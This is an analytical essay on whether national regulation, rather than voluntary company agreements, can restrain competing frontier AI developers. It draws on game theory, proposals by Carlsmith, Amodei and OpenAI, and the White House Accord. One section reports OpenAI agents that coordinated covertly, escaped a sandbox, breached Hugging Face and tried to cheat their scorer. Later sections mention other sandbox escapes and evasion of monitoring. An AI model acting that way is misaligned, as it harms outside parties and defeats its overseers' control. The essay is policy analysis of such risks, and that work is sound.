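# Domestic regulation as a way to restrain AI development across competing companies

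## What capability restraint means and why companies struggle to do it alone

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Discussion centres on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these developers are in the United States. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so a company that slows down alone can expect the others to pass it.

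Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead examined that offer in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Yet Anthropic and its rivals are still building more capable models. A national government might be able to resolve this, because it can bind every developer in its territory to the same limits at once.

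The safety work that needs time concerns two risks. One is misuse, such as people using AI to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and people can no longer stop them. Research on making AI systems do what their developers intend is usually called alignment.

### Training, internal use and release

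A frontier model can do harm well before the public hears of it. To train a model, a developer adjusts it using vast amounts of text, then has it attempt tasks and rewards success. Much of this work now involves agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and using other software, so an unfinished model may already be taking actions with real effects. The developer may also use the model inside the company, for example on AI research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. After release, some outside users will misuse the model. If the developer also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safety advocates worry about these open-weight models in particular because users can sometimes remove the guardrails, as Perrigo reported in *The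 OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

A rule that applied only at release would still catch many of the dangers of misuse, and a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to build it. But the company may still want the model if it speeds up its own research, and there are signs that AI is now doing this. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's scores on one benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).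 If METR is right about the cause, models used inside a company are helping to build their successors, and a regulator who waits for release may see a model only after it has done that work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their true capabilities. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems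 to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Perrigo reported that for several days OpenAI's employees did not know what was happening. OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation run.

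Amodei concedes that the damage was small. He worries that a swarm of agents with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. If the incident was an ordinary security failure, OpenAI can repair it without anybody slowing down. However, researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI also changed its explanation. It first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to misalignment, because the company's models had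 resorted to illegitimate strategies to solve hard tasks. If this revised account is correct, the remedy includes research of uncertain length, and the case for restraint is that developers should not build the more capable swarm before that research is done.

The model that drove the intrusion was not on sale, which is important for the design of rules. Constantin pointed out that European rules might not cover it.

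### How fast the frontier moves

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators first estimate the human time for each task in a collection. They then fit a curve for each agent relating task length to its chance of success, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks mostly involve software, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any ten hours of office work.

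The latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could affect the doubling time too, but the analyst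 had no data to test this.

The doubling time is arguably the more useful number for a regulator. If the trend holds, by the time an official finishes a year-long review of a model, newer models will handle tasks ten times as long as the reviewed model can. A developer that stops for a year falls behind by about the same factor, provided its rivals keep to the trend.

### Restraint by one company and by many

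Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* that capability restraint is one of three abilities safe development depends on. The other two are safety progress, which lets people develop more capable AI safely, and risk evaluation, which tracks and forecasts how dangerous a given step would be. In his account, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range, and restraint holds the frontier back in the meantime. Restraint also depends on evaluation, since a developer that misjudges its safety range will not know when to stop.

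In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down through dealings with one another or with an outside authority such as a government. Individual restraint is attractive because a cautious company can act without waiting for others. It also carries less danger of concentrating power over AI, because nobody has to build an institution strong enough to restrain everyone else.

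One way for a company to restrain itself is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A developer that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety, slowing down for as long as it can without falling behind. The length of the lead limits how long it can do this, and the lead may be short if everyone is racing, including companies that race to gain a lead they can burn. Perrigo reported a widespread view that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by three to six months. The gap between the top two closed developers is presumably shorter. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. These are rough numbers from different people, but if they are anywhere near right, no company's lead is long enough to provide the extra time Amodei wants.

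A company can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though this means falling behind. It might do so because it judges the risks of continuing too high, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. It might also hope to take a little pressure off the others, or want to act as it would wish every company in its position to act. Carlsmith notes that such a company could still produce safety research that benefits everyone, and would probably have more resources for it. But it cannot remove the danger, because the companies still racing would continue to pose it. Similarly, Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause of its own "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic has also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

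Public appeals have not solved the problem either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That is probably part of the reason, but some people in the industry also saw little point in a pause at the time, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Amodei still sees little point in a pause at that stage, arguing that the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

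Collective restraint is an attempt to get around these limits. Developers can make commitments to one another and let outsiders verify them, or a government can impose the same limits on all of them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for restraining companies within one country, and plausibly within its close allies, because getting private actors to coordinate is a normal function of government. He is still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. Restraint between countries is harder still, because no world body has the kind of authority over governments that a government has over companies.

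### What a state can require

A state has several tools for restraining AI developers. Disclosure duties require developers to report or publish what they know about their models' risks, their safety practices and any serious incidents. Liability makes developers pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Supervision gives officials or approved outsiders continuing oversight of a company's work. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI developer, and cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees. Prior approval makes an activity illegal until an authority or certifier permits it.

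A government can combine disclosure duties, liability, supervision and approval requirements, but these tools work differently when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. If the law imposes only disclosure duties or liability, the developer may proceed despite the uncertainty. Supervisors may be able to stop the developer, depending on their legal powers. If the law requires approval, the developer must wait for it and provide evidence that the model is safe.

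Carlsmith's own proposal is of this last kind. He argues that a company whose work carries a real risk of human extinction should have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough. The safety case should be at least as detailed as what the law requires of nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear safety standards. He says this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

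The proposal's effect depends on whether "proceed" means starting a training run, using a model inside the company, or selling it. A certificate required only for sale would not have covered the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, while one required before training would have to be based on predictions about a model that does not yet exist. The proposal also needs a certifier who understands the systems and is independent of the companies that build them, and a standard specific enough that a company could fail it.

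Supporters of binding national regulation argue that only the state can make every developer in a country wait, including unwilling ones. Others favor voluntary limits and agreements between companies, which can begin without new legislation and draw on developers' knowledge of their own systems. Opponents of regulating AI development expect it to delay large benefits, protect established firms from competition and let countries without such rules take the lead.

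## The case for binding national regulation

Carlsmith argues for national rules in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI for the sake of safety. He finds it "extremely natural" for a government to step in if unregulated AI development would put the whole human species at meaningful risk and part of that risk comes from companies failing to coordinate. The essay assumes that loss of control is a danger worth taking seriously, so it offers little to readers who think the danger is negligible.

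### Carlsmith's premises

The coordination premise most directly addresses the companies' complaint about their rivals. Governments routinely coordinate private actors, and a statute also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. But the need for coordination justifies only a common limit and doesn't determine which one. For example, a cap on the computing power used in training would bind every company equally without requiring any of them to write a safety case.

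The argument also needs a state that can enforce its rules. Governments already ban some research, including work on chemical and biological weapons, and Carlsmith thinks that a serious effort to enforce such a law usually deters most people. He expects the temptation to break the law to be stronger in AI. Training a frontier model takes a large, power-hungry data center, which is hard to hide, but research on better algorithms leaves fewer physical traces. To be highly confident that nobody in the country was doing such research, a government would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". He therefore claims that a law would deter well enough, which is most plausible for a handful of large, well-known companies.

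The final premise is about how much proof of safety to require. Carlsmith grants that one can argue that governments overregulate flight, medicines, banking and nuclear power, but he thinks a risk to everyone's life warrants at least as much proof as a reactor or an airliner does. This premise does not depend on competition, so it would apply equally to a monopolist. It also leaves open whether AI developers can supply the proof that society should demand.

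Carlsmith does not want the standard to be as high as possible. He criticizes advocates who would hold AI back until somebody produces a formal proof of safety, or who favor restraint even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast delay would lower it. Delay is also dangerous, because people keep dying of causes that advanced AI might prevent, and other catastrophes remain possible. He puts these background risks at roughly 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilization. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, but maybe not for decades. The estimate is rough, but a certifier could use it to set a standard short of certainty.

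The companies would go on competing while the certifier judged their safety cases. They would not have to merge or show one another their methods, although the certifier would see their trade secrets and would need staff who kept them confidential. Carlsmith compares such a body to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft without building any. Unlike plans for restraint that would gather AI development into a single project, this approach would leave development with separate companies. The certifier would still have the power to halt development, which a government could misuse or the companies could capture.

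Carlsmith is only comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will pass AI laws with real force as the technology changes people's lives, and that some of these laws will address loss of control. He treats whether they will be enough as a separate question.

### Why companies cut corners on safety

The coordination problem was known well before the current race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that the outside incentives that lead companies to make safe products also apply to AI companies, but more weakly. Customers normally avoid dangerous products, but few can judge how safe a complex model is. Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. And much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall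 on people who were never the company's customers.

Competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals become more likely to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, called this a collective action problem because every company would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

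They also asked why drug companies have not raced to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a great deal from reaching the market first. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI law, but they offer it only as the most plausible explanation and do not test it. Their analysis also assumes that the first company to build a system gains at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be false, since latecomers do better in many markets.

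### A game with two companies

A small example shows what a law would have to change. Two companies each choose whether to race or go slow. As illustrative values, each company assigns 1 to a future in which it leads, 0.8 to one in which its rival leads, 0.9 to a shared outcome and 0 to a catastrophe. Each puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it wins the race, 60% if its rival wins and 10% if both go slow. It considers a rival's victory riskier because it thinks its own safety work is better. These risk figures come from Carlsmith, whose own example is about two countries.

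If both companies go slow, each then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If only one races, it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and the other gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets the average of 0.50 and 0.32, which is 0.41.

The table adds two other sets of beliefs. In the low-risk game, each company puts the risk of any race at 5% and the risk of going slow together at 2%. In the last column, the company sees no risk.

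| What happens | Carlsmith's risks | Low risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| You race alone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Both race | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| You slow alone | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With Carlsmith's risk figures, a company should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Going slow is better if the rival goes slow (0.81 against 0.50), and racing is better if the rival races (0.41 against 0.32). So there are two stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Carlsmith draws much of his game theory from Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. He thinks AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than people assume, and he finds this hopeful because players who trust one another to keep a bargain don't have to be forced to keep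 it.

According to Askell and colleagues, a company should go slow when *p* × (both slow) + (1 − *p*) × (slow alone) is greater than *p* × (race alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race), where *p* is the probability that its rival goes slow. With Carlsmith's risks, this comes to *p* > 0.225, so the company needs to think its rival only about 23% likely to go slow. But a frontier developer has several rivals. Suppose there are four, any one of them can spoil the outcome by racing, and the payoffs stay the same. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to be about 69% confident that each will go slow.

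A law helps mainly by assuring each company that the others face the same limits and that somebody is checking. The penalties can be modest, because companies that trust the system don't want to cheat.

Rapid progress makes cheating harder to catch in time. Companies choose repeatedly whether to cooperate, which usually helps, because a company can respond to a rival's cheating by racing too. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress weakens this threat, since a single round may decide the outcome. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that cheats undetected for three months may already be well ahead.

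### When companies see less risk

The low-risk game is much less favorable to restraint. If the rival goes slow, racing is worth 0.95 and going slow is worth 0.88. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.86 and going slow is worth 0.76. Each company therefore races whatever the other does, although both would prefer to go slow together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it, because a company certain that its rival would go slow would still race.

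A company that shares the outcome instead of leading gets a tenth less value from it, so it will match a slow rival only if racing would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than a tenth. Racing cuts it by that much with Carlsmith's figures, where the chance falls from 90% to 50%, but not in the low-risk game, where it falls only from 98% to 95%. If going slow together still carries a 2% risk, the risk from racing has to reach about 12% before a company will voluntarily match a slow rival.

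Below that point the law has to penalize racing. Racing against a slow rival gains a company about 0.07, so the expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it) must be larger than this. An expected penalty of 0.08 would keep two law-abiding companies slow, but a company that thought its rival was about to cheat would still gain by cheating too. Removing that incentive as well takes an expected penalty above about 0.10. If regulators catch one violation in five, the actual penalty then has to be worth about half the value of leading in AI.

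A company that denies the risk altogether is even harder to bring into an agreement. It races whatever its rival does, and sees no gain even from an agreement that everybody keeps, because going slow together and racing together are both worth 0.90 to it. Carlsmith likewise argues that actors who do not believe in the danger will rush forward regardless and would not want to sign up to a slowdown. A cautious rival that knows this company will race also races, because racing is then worth 0.41 to it and going slow only 0.32.

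A law may add most to a voluntary agreement here, because a government does not need the denier's consent. An expected penalty above 0.10 would make the denier go slow purely out of self-interest, and the cautious company could then go slow by choice. The denier would presumably lobby hard against such a law.

### Which game the companies are in

AI companies have recently talked as if they were in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to do the same. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development. The signers say that intense competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found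 rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agree that development needs to slow. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

The details of the petition come from 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report on an Axios story, which calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The signers' description fits either game, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. An offer to slow down if others do is also weak evidence, because a company that intended to cheat would make the same offer to get its rivals to slow down. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting penalties large enough to hurt it, or opening its work to inspectors before being required to.

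### Amodei's case for testing before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Until then he had mostly supported disclosure requirements. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He decided it was time for binding rules because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after.

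Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A developer would have to submit its most powerful models to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-authorized private organizations could run the tests. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four dangers and guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

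Amodei's proposal and Carlsmith's could lead to different outcomes when the tests are inconclusive. Under Carlsmith's rule, the developer would have to wait because nobody had certified the model. Amodei writes that models should have to meet high safety standards, but the government could use the power he describes only if it determined that a model was too risky. If officials could not determine this, the developer might be free to proceed.

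A release test also does not cover internal use, including the kind that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei had begun to address this problem by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators, limits on the overall pace of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

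Anthropic's companion proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests civil fines tied to global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations. That is better than a fixed fine, which a large company could treat as a fee. Revenue-based fines may still be too small if a company expects its lead to be worth many years of revenue, or doubts that regulators will catch it. Blocking a release reduces the value of the lead itself. In the low-risk game, a rule that cut the value of an illegal lead by a little over 7% would be enough to remove the temptation to race against a slow rival.

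Some people would rather rely on lawsuits than on regulation. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it cannot ensure safety alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Another reason, which Askell and colleagues had already given, is that a court can punish a company after an accident only if the accident was not catastrophic and the legal system can still enforce its judgments. For the dangers that worry Carlsmith most, the law has to apply before an accident happens.

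Some of Amodei's critics also want binding rules. The commentator Dave Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom, and argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that regulation steers a technology by rewarding some uses and punishing others. But he does not think the AI industry can be trusted to restrain itself, and in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei's concern has not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. He is also unimpressed by the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect, he says, because serious government penalties back them. This is a good objection, and it supports the case for legislation.

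### Whether a government would coordinate well

Carlsmith gives good reasons to think that a state is the right kind of body to coordinate companies, but any particular government may still do it badly. He himself worries that bungled restraint might produce backlash and polarization without making anyone safer. Askell and colleagues warned that officials who cannot measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient, and that bad rules can increase the danger to the public. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's similar point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. Waiting for better information is also risky, because a technology's effects often become clear only once they are hard to control.

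The two-company game gives some idea of how much harm regulatory mistakes could do. With Carlsmith's risks, suppose the government enforces its limits against a cautious company but not against its rival. The cautious company slows alone and gets 0.32, instead of the 0.41 it would have got without any law. By its own estimates, the chance of catastrophe rises from 55% to 60%. Or suppose both companies obey but spend the delay on paperwork, and the risk falls only to 45% instead of 10%. Going slow together is then worth 0.495, slightly less than the 0.50 that either company could get by racing alone, so the law gives each of them a reason to cheat.

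A weak law can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both can put effort into safety. The law sets a minimum level of safety for the second company, below the level the two would have reached without a law. In some versions of the model, the final product becomes less safe because the first company responds by leaving more of the safety work to the second. This cannot happen if the minimum is at least as high as the unregulated level. The model covers a supplier and its customer rather than two rival labs, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that a weak law is always better than none.

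To reduce the chance of mistakes, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulation for now and build up the ability to regulate competently, in case it becomes clear that regulation is needed. This makes sense for a government with few AI experts, and a certifier will need experts under any law. But regulation could then come too late. Amodei thinks that even the early steps governments are taking are at least a year behind the technology, and Congress can take several years to act. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger also risks that the evidence will be a disaster it can't survive.

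A government may also prefer not to coordinate the companies at all. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that they can make their countries secure by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race. A government that thinks this way is competing with other governments much as the companies compete with each other, and may see its own companies' restraint as a loss. Donald Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that US legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but the White House may not welcome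 one.

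## The case for voluntary limits and agreements between companies

AI companies can act before Congress does. Their researchers are usually the first to see a model misbehave, and their executives can halt a training run the same day. A regulator would have to hear about the problem, understand it and find the legal power to act. So it makes some sense for companies to set limits themselves, alone or together, at least until governments know enough to write good rules.

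A recent exchange shows how quickly voluntary cooperation can work. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the company's training progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He conceded that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's equivalent in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies rarely share such data, and a legislature would have struggled to get it from them in two weeks.

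The other main argument is that good practices spread, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

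This claim comes from an interested party, but it is plausible that rivals would copy practices that help a company recruit or sell. A rival that copies Anthropic's safety testing, for example, gains some of the same reputation. Rivals are less likely to copy a pause, because they can catch up or get ahead by continuing development.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

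Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
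- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The accord applies to training as well as deployment, so it covers some activity that a test before release would miss. But the outside auditor only has to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the model is safe enough. A company with weak controls that work as intended could pass. The auditor reports to the board and cannot stop a training run, and the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

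The accord has no enforcer and no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The accord may have a little legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, has acted against companies that broke their own published privacy promises. However, its promises are so general that few breaches would be clear-cut.

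The signatories and the White House disagree about what the accord is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What companies have done alone

Some companies have gone further than the accord requires. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, when an agent escaped a training sandbox, it paused again, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates this pause from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI said this had "a real competitive cost", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much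 smarter than people AI can get* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in November and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The waiting period is an experiment, but it restrains internal use, which few rules cover.

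These pauses are short compared with the speed of the field. On METR's trend, the length of task that AI agents can handle grows by about 7% in 11 days and about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic's delay does not stop the field for six weeks, because its rivals and its own smaller-scale research continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That forecast could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the gain would be about a month at most, and Amodei wants an extra year or two.

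The pauses look better when judged as repairs. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A company that finds a flaw in its containment should stop and fix it whatever its rivals do, and voluntary action seems well suited to such repairs.

### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make a more ambitious proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They argue that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want companies to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

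Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of reducing it.

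Pachocki had made the technical case a week earlier. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, a limit on perplexity could restrain abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

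The companies would have to agree quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would have taken about 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves competitors little time to negotiate an agreement.

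The companies would also need a common way of measuring. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 700 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their log-perplexities are then 0.70 and 0.56, so the second looks much closer to the limit. The companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing on the same text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

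Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to relying on pretraining loss. His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's models, as reported by 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not change the pretraining loss.

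Kaplan also argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies held at the limit could also spend the time finding better ways to train, and then move faster once it was lifted.

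Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are an improvement, but companies could manipulate them too, so someone outside the company would have to check them. As Constantin observed, Altman and Brockman do not say who that would be, where the first limit should go, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

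### When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

If the companies agreed on a limit, their lawyers might advise them not to sign. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains how a court might apply it to a pause.

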